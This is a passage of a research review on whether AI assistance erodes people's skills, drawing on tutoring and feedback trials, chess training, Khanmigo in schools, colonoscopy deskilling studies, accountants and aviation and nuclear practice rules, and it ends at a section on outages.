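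### Showing people how they use the assistant

In August 2026, Maier and colleagues ran a preregistered trial, registering their predictions and analysis before collecting data. The participants, 704 UK adults, practised ten fraction problems and then did six more without AI. During practice, the assistant explained the method by default and gave the full answer only to people who explicitly asked for it.

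Maier and colleagues gave some participants feedback on their own use of the assistant. After each practice problem, a language model read their chats and wrote a short three-part note. The first part described how they had used the assistant, for example by asking for the solution before writing anything down. The second explained what this meant for their practice, for example that they had read the working instead of producing it. The third pointed to something only they could judge, such as whether they could have found the first step themselves. A bar also showed how much of the working had come from them and how much from the assistant. The researchers told the model never to recommend using the assistant less, because participants might then have cut back just to please the researchers.

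To reward effort, the experiment gave other participants 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. Everyone else earned 10 points for any correct answer. The points had no cash value.

| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test score without AI |
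|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds that they would solve a test problem alone by about half (odds ratio 1.51). It raised test scores by about five percentage points, or 0.16 standard deviations. Points for effort had no significant effect on either outcome.

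The improvement in test scores is uncertain. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check for a change only in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.98 to 2.33, which just includes 1, the value for no effect. Even if the true effect is 0.16 standard deviations, a repeat of the same size would have only about a 50% chance of reaching two-sided significance. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size would need about 600 people with feedback and 600 without.

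People with feedback were about as likely as the AI-only group to ask for at least one full answer, but less likely to do it repeatedly. After requesting one, they requested another on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without feedback. The points scheme, by contrast, made people use the assistant less in general, possibly including for guidance, which lost them no points. People could also game the scheme. One participant had the assistant multiply 18 by 21 and then simplify 140/378. This counted as asking for an intermediate result, so a correct answer still earned five points.

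There may have been little harm for either design to prevent. The AI-only group scored 2.6 points below the group without AI, with a margin of error from about 10 points worse to 5 points better. That range includes no harm as well as the six-point gap in Liu and colleagues' larger fraction experiment. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever asked for a full answer, whereas most of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' experiment mainly asked for answers. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask explicitly discouraged people. If so, this requirement may help as much as the notes, but they didn't test it separately.

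Maier and colleagues think general-purpose assistants could give such feedback by default. In their example, an assistant tells a student that it has solved five problems of the same type that week and chose the hard step each time. This requires memory, so personalisation could help protect a skill here. The charity worker's assistant could point out that it has written the opening page of the last eight reports. The worker might well stop reading such notes after a few months, though, and participants in the trial saw them for only one session.

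### Who controls the help, and when it comes

Designers were trying to slow people down before chatbots became common. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested "cognitive forcing functions", obstacles such as a checklist or a timer that make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the experiment, in which 200 people recruited online worked with a simulated AI that sometimes gave deliberately wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, people who faced these obstacles made better decisions than people who only got explanations. But they disliked the obstacles, and people who already tended to think things through benefited most.

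Later work has not solved this problem. Designers can get people to rely less on an AI, but it is much harder to get them to rely on it when, and only when, it is right. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson on this difficulty. Buçinca's group later built a system that asks questions to estimate how much each user will rely on the AI, and intervenes more with those who rely on it heavily. This research concerns decisions people make with the AI's advice in front of them, not what they can do without it.

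A chess trial did test people without AI, and it lasted much longer. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes the 12-week training programme, which Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran with over 200 chess students. The students all played against a computer opponent matched to their level. At important moments, the software alerted them that there was a best move to find, and after they moved it showed whether they had found it. Half the students could also press a button at any time to see the best move.

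Students with the button improved by 30%, compared with 64% for students without it. They did better in training games but worse when tested without AI, and Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the difference was still there weeks after the programme ended. Their use of the button rose from about five requests a game in the first week to 11 in the last. Motivated students lost less by having the button, but skilled players were no better protected than beginners.

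INSEAD Knowledge concludes that designers should resist giving users unlimited control over help. The trial doesn't quite establish this, because the button both let students choose when to get help and gave them a kind of help that the others never had. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the researchers' description of their platform, makes clear that the automatic alerts never gave away the move in advance. A button that only gave alerts might have been harmless, and automatic answers might have been as bad as answers on request. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the alerts themselves helped or hurt.

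Practising less may explain part of the gap. Students with the button played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made the training feel less rewarding. The researchers found that the losses came from requests on problems that were hard but within a student's reach, while requests on very easy or very hard problems made little difference. This finding would be useful to designers, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups because students chose when to press the button.

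The chess students knew that they were relying on the button too much and that this was bad for their learning. That seems to conflict with Maier and colleagues' result, in which people changed their habits after being made aware of them. A general belief may be easier to ignore than a specific note about what you did a minute ago. Alternatively, awareness may change behaviour for an afternoon but lose its effect over 12 weeks. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding the notes to a long programme like the chess one.

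Knowledge at Wharton suggests making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of hints per session, but the trial tested neither. The alerts also depended on a chess engine that can identify the best move, and no equivalent exists for a funding report. The charity worker's assistant could still flag a paragraph as important without rewriting it, though it would sometimes flag the wrong one.

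### Help that increases and then fades

Teachers usually plan to withdraw support as a learner improves, which educators call fading. Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, point out that fading is hard to time for both human teachers and AI systems. A learner who loses support too early gets stuck, and one who keeps it too long comes to depend on it.

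Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, built a programming tutor that adjusts how much help it gives one question at a time. Suppose a learner is writing a program to calculate bus fares and hasn't decided whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. When they ask for help, the tutor names the decision and says where to look for the answer. If that doesn't work, it adds a specific hint, and then works through a smaller problem of the same kind. If the learner is still stuck, it makes that one decision for them. As soon as the learner uses the help, the tutor returns to the lightest level.

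Hou and colleagues compared this tutor with an assistant that did whatever the learner asked and with a tutor that only asked questions. The 131 adults in the study each did three short programming tasks, using a different system for each.

| | Does what is asked | Only asks questions | Increases and fades help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort spent on working out the approach (1–5) | 2.95 | 3.27 | 3.28 |
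| Frustration (1–5) | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Sessions in which the tutor put its own work into the learner's workspace | 24% | 9% | 48% |
| Sessions in which the tutor gave away the full answer | 60% | 16% | 6% |

Learners reported putting as much effort into working out their approach with the fading tutor as with the one that only asked questions, and they reported less frustration. The fading tutor added code or plans to the workspace twice as often as the unrestricted assistant, but mostly in pieces and after the learner had settled the decisions involved. This would suit someone who wants to keep their judgement and doesn't mind losing practice at typing code. The charity worker might decide what to tell a funder and in what order, then let the assistant write the sentences.

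But Hou and colleagues never tested anyone without a tutor, so they can't say whether the extra thinking left people more capable. They also analysed only people who had finished all three tasks, which excluded 31 of the 162 who started. The tutor's support faded within a single task and could always resume, whereas a teacher who fades support over a term eventually leaves the student to work alone.

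The most useful result may be about when a tutor should reduce its help. The tutor could see only what the learner typed or pasted, and nearly half the times it reduced its help, it did so after a message that didn't answer its question. The tutor later had to make 29% of the decisions that were still open when the learner's message had been about the decision in question, compared with 40% when it had been about something else. Long explanations were no better than short ones as a sign that the learner was ready for less help. An AI tutor that treats a long reply as evidence of understanding will therefore sometimes withdraw help from people who haven't understood.

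### Prompts that structure the work

People who ask an AI to write something can also hand over the planning. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface meant to prevent this by having users plan first. In the study, 297 American workers used GPT-5.3 to write two professional briefs, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid working. For the first brief, about half the workers had to fill in panels before the AI wrote a draft. In one panel, they described the message, the reader and what the reader should do afterwards. In the next, they chose from options the AI had generated for that task, covering the analysis, the structure and the issues to include. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

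The panels improved the first brief by 0.29 standard deviations, and people who had used them also did better on the second, by 0.21. A language model scored the briefs, but human raters who read 107 of them also preferred those by people who had used the panels. The panels added time only to the first brief, which took 27.8 minutes with them and 16.4 without. Both groups took just under 11 minutes on the second.

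The lasting improvement was in how people used the AI. On the second brief, people who had used the panels gave it clearer goals and divided the task up better. Participants wrote both briefs with AI, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone got better at writing without it.

<br>

Three days later, Kewenig and colleagues asked people what their two briefs had been about. Among those who replied, 65% of the people who had used the panels could name the topic of the first brief, compared with 46% of the others. For the second brief, the figures were 54% and 38%. These percentages are imprecise because only 159 people replied. Naming a topic is a very easy test, yet most of the others failed it for each brief.

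People who had used the panels rated the AI as less helpful and more demanding, even though their work was better. Kewenig and colleagues cite a similar result from Ghosh and colleagues' 2026 comparison of cognitive forcing functions, in which the function that most reduced over-reliance was not the one people found most helpful. A company that chooses features by user ratings would therefore tend to drop the ones that work. Many users also avoid planning when they can. On the second brief, 40% of all participants pasted in much of the task's wording as their prompt, despite a cash bonus for the best briefs.

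Two other experiments that Kewenig and colleagues cite did test unaided work. In one, students who had to come up with ideas before using a language model did no better at first but gained the most on a later task without it. This supports the proposal that users attempt a task before seeing the assistant's version. In the other, people practised writing cover letters with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples. They put in less effort than others while practising, but later wrote better letters alone than people who had used web search or received feedback from human editors. So learning more doesn't always require more effort. The charity worker's new colleague might learn a lot from reading a good opening page if they then write one themselves.

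### Study modes and the problem of getting people to use them

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer versions of their chatbots for learning, called ChatGPT Study Mode, Gemini Guided Learning and Claude Learning Mode. *Designing Against Deskilling* says all three emphasise guiding questions and support for the learner's own reasoning, but it cites the companies' announcements, not trials of whether students learn more. The guarded tutor in Turkey is a reasonable guide to what such a mode might achieve, although it relied on teachers' solutions, which a general chatbot lacks.

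*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes Google's 2025 trial of a related system, LearnLM, in five British secondary schools. LearnLM is a Google DeepMind model trained for teaching. Students tutored with messages from the model did at least as well as students with a human tutor alone. However, a human expert checked each message before sending it, and the software opened the chat after a student gave a wrong answer. A student using a study mode at home has no expert checking the messages and has to start the conversation.

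Students also have to leave the mode switched on. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students turned off an assistant's guardrails when the software let them. In another study they cite, pupils whose AI would only ask questions went from doing the minimum to refusing to take part. Even a tutor with no off switch needs some way to help people who are truly stuck, and students can exploit it. Hou and colleagues' question-only tutor gave the full answer to learners who said they were giving up, and it is impossible to tell from the records how many of them meant it. Woollaston and colleagues warn that when a system asks students to reflect, they may similarly type anything to get past the question.

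The largest test of a tutor that withholds answers took place in 18 Tennessee middle schools between 2024 and 2026. The tutor was Khanmigo, an AI tool launched in 2023 by Khan Academy, an online learning organisation. Within each school, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy's practice exercises with Khanmigo in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades continued their usual lessons, which in most schools included other practice software.

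Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per school year on the district's standard mathematics test, and about 0.08 in the second year. These averages include students who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. For a student who took part throughout the second year, the estimated gain was 0.14. Sal Khan emphasises this higher figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He founded Khan Academy, which did not run the study. Both figures are legitimate, but a school deciding whether to buy the programme should expect a gain closer to the lower one.

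Neither figure can be attributed to the AI tutor alone, because the exercises and the tutor were introduced together. Oreopoulos and Low note that earlier, non-randomised research found similar gains per hour from the same exercises without Khanmigo. Students' chat records also suggest that the tutor added little. Almost all students (96%) tried it, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. According to Chalkbeat, in many of the others students went off topic or tried to get Khanmigo to give them the answer. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat open automatically on each exercise page, but this had no detectable effect on how much students used it.

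The Turkish students used their guarded tutor much more willingly. One likely reason is that their practice scores counted towards their grades. Oreopoulos and Low also ran a smaller experiment with one class, in which they randomised access to an AI tutor and whether students had to use it after a mistake. AI help made students more likely to get the next question right. The effect on a short test a week later was positive but small and uncertain.

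Adults at work can get around a restriction even more easily than schoolchildren, because nobody is supervising them. Restrictions might work better in a personalised assistant that has a lot of information about its user. If the charity worker's assistant makes them write the first page, they can open another chatbot, but it won't have the past reports or details of what each funder likes. This is speculation, and having that information also makes the assistant harder to leave.

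### Effects, follow-up and cost

| Design | Main result | AI off during the test? | Last test | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on AI use | 0.16 standard deviations | Yes | Same session | Reading a short note after each problem |
| Chess alerts without an answer button | 64% improvement, compared with 30% | Yes | Weeks after a 12-week programme | Worse results in training games |
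| Khan Academy with Khanmigo | 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year | Yes | During two school years | No extra lesson time |
| Cognitive forcing functions | Better decisions when the AI was wrong | No | Same session | Delay and annoyance |
| Help that increases and fades | More effort on the approach than with an unrestricted assistant | No | Same session | 17 messages per task, compared with 5 |
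| Planning panels | 0.29 standard deviations, then 0.21 without the panels | No | Same session for writing, three days for recall | 11 extra minutes, once |

The sizes of these effects depend heavily on the comparison. Maier and colleagues compared feedback with the same assistant without feedback, whereas Khanmigo was compared with teachers and other software, so its smaller effect doesn't mean it is a worse design. The chess percentages can't be converted to standard deviations without knowing how much the students' scores varied. If brief use of an open chatbot lowers scores by about 0.2 standard deviations, as the larger experiments suggest, feedback that raises them by 0.16 would recover most of the loss.

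The chess trial best combines long use with unaided testing, and its result favours the simplest change, leaving out the button that gives the answer. That is easy in a training programme, where nobody needs the answer for its own sake, but the charity worker needs the report. For the worker, feedback is the easiest design to try first, because it takes seconds to read and leaves the drafts available. The planning panels would add up to four hours a year if the worker used them for all 20 reports, but would mostly train the worker to brief the assistant. The new colleague's position is more like the chess students', so they could spend their first few months with an assistant that points out weak paragraphs but doesn't rewrite them.

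## Medicine, accounting, aviation and nuclear power: skill loss and required practice

The closest evidence on experienced people like the charity worker comes from professions that automated part of the work after their members had learned it. Nobody randomly assigned doctors, accountants or pilots to work with automation for years, so something else may have caused any decline in their skills, a problem the experiments mostly avoid. But the law requires a minimum of recent practice in two of these professions, and AI users have no such requirement.

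### Polish doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a flexible camera, looking partly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspicious growths on the screen during the examination.

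In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Because of a separate trial at the centres, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these with colonoscopies that the same doctors had done in the three months before the AI arrived. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

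Before they started using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. If the AI caused the whole fall, then on days without it the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about one of every 17 patients examined.

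### Different patients, missing times and mixed results

The patients differed before and after the AI arrived. On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after its arrival, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres gave the free appointments to people on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggests that the heavier workload may have tired the doctors. That is possible, but the extra patients replaced screening patients, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies did.

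The change in patients is harder to dismiss. Patients examined after the AI was introduced were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The statistical analysis adjusts for both age and sex, but it divides age only into under 60 and 60 or over. It can't adjust for anything the centres didn't record, and the reason for the colonoscopy was missing for more than a third of patients in each period.

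Results from the days with AI switched on make the cause even less clear. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% without AI a few months earlier, though chance could explain the gap. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. The same increase here would have raised the original rate to more than 36%. Perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate with and without AI. Or perhaps the doctors had become less watchful on all days and the AI only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues favour an explanation of the second sort, and add that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI if their control groups included doctors whom AI had already made less careful.

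The centres also didn't record withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, so nobody can tell whether the doctors hurried on days without AI or looked for just as long and saw less. A hospital could correct hurrying by timing withdrawals, but a doctor who has become worse at spotting adenomas needs practice.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also reports critics' objection that two secondary outcomes didn't significantly decline. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. This is the same proportion as in the main result, and it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.071) because the number varies a lot between patients, so it hardly counts against the study. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, because the average number found stayed at 0.06. But the doctors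 found only about 50 advanced adenomas before and 40 after, and the margin of error allows for a fall of nearly half.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with so much experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. This seems the most likely explanation if the AI was responsible at all. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping, and another in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected computer support. A doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less thoroughly when working without AI. A changed habit is no better for the patient than a lost skill, but it may be quicker to correct.

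The journal printed several letters about the study. In one, which shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors may have undergone "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, similarly classes the result as a signal, meaning that it rests on a single study or a design open to other explanations.

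### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors from 2021 to 2025. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Before the trial, seven had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies and six had done more. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 millimetres or larger. Norway's national register uses this measure because it doesn't require laboratory results.

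| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% of 678 | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their unadjusted rate was higher after AI was removed than at the start, but by then they were seeing older patients and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease. After adjustment, the difference almost disappears (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.34). The experienced doctors showed no detectable benefit from AI, or any detectable decline after it was removed (odds ratio 0.93, 0.76 to 1.12).

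The trial found no deskilling, but it doesn't flatly contradict the Polish study. The interval for the experienced doctors allows for a fall of about five points, and the difference between the Polish and Norwegian estimates could be due to chance. The trial also had no group that never used AI. The less experienced doctors would probably have improved over nearly two years anyway, which could hide a loss. Three of these doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

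Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on the system. It didn't improve their results, and some found its sound signal disturbing.

A Japanese study provides some evidence against the timing explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) describes a hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. As in Poland, doctors performed colonoscopies with and without AI during the same period. Over three years, the detection rate without AI didn't decline, and doctors who had started with high rates continued to improve. But ordinary learning over three years could have hidden some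 harm, and this study also lacked a group of doctors with no exposure to AI.

The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points to another result from the same hospital. Doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, with more than double the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. But the hospital didn't assign patients at random, so sicker patients may have gone to the rooms without AI. This explanation seems more plausible for cancers, which are presumably harder to overlook than tiny polyps. Still, the letter raises a problem for independent-performance checks, because a doctor could keep up their score on small adenomas while getting worse at finding the growths that matter most.

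Trainees may even benefit from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures, but the study included only six doctors. The colonoscopy studies give hospitals a good reason to measure how well doctors work without AI, but they don't reliably show how much skill experienced doctors lose, if any.

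### Accountants who lost their software

The doctors had AI for only some of their work. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened when a Finnish IT services firm took away a program that its accountants had relied on completely for one complicated task.

The program calculated how much value assets such as cars and machinery lose each year. This is difficult in Finland because a company's accounts and its tax return can treat the loss differently, and accountants must track the differences for years. The program tracked them automatically, filled in a form just like the tax office's, and prepared answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. In 2015 the firm decided to replace it with a general accounting system that left accountants to do much of this work by hand.

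The accountants then found that they didn't know how to calculate and report some of the losses. They also hadn't known everything the old system did, so they had been unable to tell the firm what the new one needed. The people choosing the new system left out a function that allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax return, because they thought it was a "luxury feature". Nobody did the allocations for two years, and the accountants noticed only when the balance sheet figures didn't match.

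Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) returned to the firm for a longer study, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, which included two accountants they call Sue and Amy. Sue had done the task by hand before the program arrived and had since forgotten parts of it (deskilling). Amy had joined at about the same time as the program and had never learned the finer points (never-skilling). While the program was running, neither problem showed in their reports, and the tax office had no complaints.

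The firm had taken precautions. The program could explain its calculations, its vendor offered training, and the firm made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations, and Amy remembered losing interest during the training because the program already handled changes in the law. The precautions gave the accountants information they had no immediate reason to use, without requiring any of them to do the calculations.

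To recover, the accountants copied the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet and worked out how it had reached its numbers. They checked their new calculations against past cases, which they could still open in the old program. They also wrote manuals together, took courses, and bought advice from the vendor whose program the firm had dropped. The charity worker could do something similar with old reports if the charity owned copies.

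This is a case study of one firm. Only three people had experience of both systems, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed them but never tested them. Some of the disruption would have happened even if nobody had forgotten anything, because the new system did less. The old program was also rule-based software that hardly ever made mistakes, which is partly why the accountants stopped checking it. The charity worker's assistant makes more errors, which might keep the worker more alert, but an employer shouldn't count on that when the errors look as convincing as the rest of the draft.

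### What pilots forget

Airlines have had decades to study the same problem. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand control was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying by hand, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats this as the best-established template for how automation affects skill.

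Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once and had no earlier scores to compare with, so they could show which skills were weak but not how far each had declined. Summaries of the study tend to leave out this limitation. Still, the pattern fits the forgetting curves in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, which fall faster for cognitive skills than for physical ones. For the charity worker, writing a clear sentence might be the equivalent of hand control. Deciding what a funder needs to know is closer to what the pilots found hard, so the worker should practise that first.

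Recent practice seems to matter more than a long career. Gan and Gan describe a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann of 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew an approach by hand. Recent flying predicted their performance better than total experience or time since flight school. The pilots' schedules weren't random, so this is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that ten years of writing reports will protect the charity worker's skill indefinitely.

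Short periods of manual work can also help people notice when automation fails. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. People were poor at noticing when the automation failed. The researchers then had some of them do the engine task by hand for ten minutes before returning it to the automation. Afterwards, these people caught more of its failures than those whose engine task had stayed automated.

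The break probably restored people's attention rather than a lost skill, as Margondai and colleagues expect of their quiet period. The charity worker could try this with little effort by occasionally checking every figure in one draft against the spreadsheet, which might make them more careful with the next few drafts.

In 2013, according to Gan and Gan, an increase in manual handling errors led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to encourage airlines to include manual flying in ordinary flights and in training. The FAA's reason was that constant use of automation doesn't reinforce the skill. Later that year a working group from government and industry made a similar recommendation.

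In a 2016 audit, the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. The FAA was also not well placed to find out how often pilots flew by hand, so it couldn't tell whether they were following the advice it had given three years earlier. An employer that tells its staff to keep practising without AI will have the same problem unless someone keeps a record of their practice.

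### Required practice for pilots and reactor operators

Gan and Gan report that, under American rules as of 2026, airline pilots may not fly passengers unless they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft within the preceding 90 days.

Nuclear reactor operators have stricter rules. To keep an active licence, an operator must do the job for at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of the work under supervision before resuming. Every operator must also pass an operating test each year and practise specified abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary.

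These rules combine practice and testing because neither is enough alone. Practice is easy to count, but someone can put in the hours and still be bad at the job. A yearly test can reveal that, but the problem may go unnoticed for up to a year. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* gives a forgetting curve on which a person who completely stopped using a cognitive skill would suffer nearly three quarters of the eventual loss within 90 days. The 90-day rule therefore makes most sense as a minimum for people who also fly or train regularly beyond what it requires.

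It also does little for the skills that Casner and colleagues' pilots struggled with most. Takeoffs and landings involve judgement, but they take up only a small part of most flights, and a pilot could make three of each without working out the aircraft's position unaided. A badly chosen practice rule for AI users could have the same fault. If the charity required the worker to type three reports a quarter from the assistant's outline, the worker would practise typing while the assistant still made the difficult decisions.

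A bigger problem is that the reactor rule counts ordinary shifts, worked with the plant's usual automation running, so it relies on the job itself to exercise the skill. That may not work for someone with an AI assistant. The charity worker could satisfy the rule by spending 56 hours a quarter correcting the assistant's drafts, without ever writing one. A rule for AI users would have to require some unaided work.

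Under the reactor standard, the charity worker would then have to work unaided for 56 hours a quarter, enough to write 14 of their 20 reports a year entirely unaided. On the earlier figures, the worker would lose 70% of the time the assistant saves. A rule modelled on the pilots', with three unaided first pages every 90 days, would take about nine hours a year. Neither figure comes from evidence about writing. The reactor rule is strict because a mistake could harm a great many people, so the charity would have to decide how much a bad report matters before choosing a requirement between the two.

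### Who would test AI users

The EU AI Act comes closest to a general rule on the competence of people who work with AI, but it sets no minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan explain that Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being aware of the tendency to trust automation too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how those people should stay competent once the AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could manage without it. Both articles cover only high-risk systems, which probably excludes a program that drafts grant reports.

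Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off. The Polish centres already had most of what this requires, because their AI switched off automatically on certain days and routine work then showed how doctors performed without it. Judging individual doctors this way would be slow. The 19 doctors averaged about 34 colonoscopies each without AI in three months, so one doctor would need over two years to reach the 300 required for a reliable personal rate. Patients on those days also go without any help the AI would have given, which is easier to justify while its benefit is in doubt.

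Other kinds of work have no equivalent of the adenoma detection rate. A personalised assistant takes over different tasks for each user, so a standard test might examine skills a user never handed over and miss ones they have lost. The vendor has the best record of what the assistant did, but also a commercial reason to avoid a test that shows customers they have become dependent. It would be better for the vendor to supply the record and the employer or a professional body to choose the tasks and the pass mark. At the charity, the record might show that the worker hasn't written an opening page since March, and a colleague could then ask the worker to write one.

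Deciding who should see the result is harder. If the charity worker's manager sees it, the worker has a reason to rehearse for the test or quietly use another chatbot, but if only the worker sees it, the charity can't plan for an outage. A large employer could give individuals their own scores and managers a team figure, but the charity has only two people writing reports, so a team figure wouldn't keep them anonymous. The charity could agree in advance to use the scores only for planning and training. It could also keep them out of the assistant's memory, where they would add to the profile the vendor holds.

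A pilot or reactor operator who hasn't done the required practice has to stop work until they have caught up. This works because the law forbids unqualified people to do the job and the employer can schedule someone else. Stopping people from working would be a poor response to a failed AI-off test in most offices, and sometimes in hospitals. A doctor who does badly without AI may still do well with it, and keeping them off work when the AI is available could leave patients waiting for no benefit. The hospital could instead arrange practice for that doctor and leave them off the list of people it relies on when the system is down. For the charity worker, 40 supervised hours would mean writing two and a half reports unaided, with a colleague reading each one. The charity could spread these over a few months and let the worker use the assistant for their other reports.

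Health workers seem to want something done about skill loss. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a US survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. They may not be willing to give up time to practise those skills, though. Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

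Private users would probably reject rules like those for pilots. They have no licence to lose, nobody pays them to practise, and a loss of skill harms mainly themselves, so the case for forcing them is weak. Even students, who were there to learn, often switched off an assistant's guardrails when they could. A voluntary check would have a better chance if it were short, private and produced something the user needed anyway. For example, an assistant could invite someone to write the opening of a difficult letter before it offers a draft, then show them an opening they wrote unaided a year earlier, so that they could judge whether they had got worse and whether that mattered to them.

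## Outages, bans and withdrawals: what happens when the system disappears

An outage tests everyone who relies on an AI system, including people who would never agree to a check. It mainly reveals D, the gap between someone's work with the system and their work without it, because users lose the system's help and the information stored in it at the same time. Few interruptions provide the comparison group that researchers need to measure R, the effect of past use on unaided performance.

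### Four days without a chatbot

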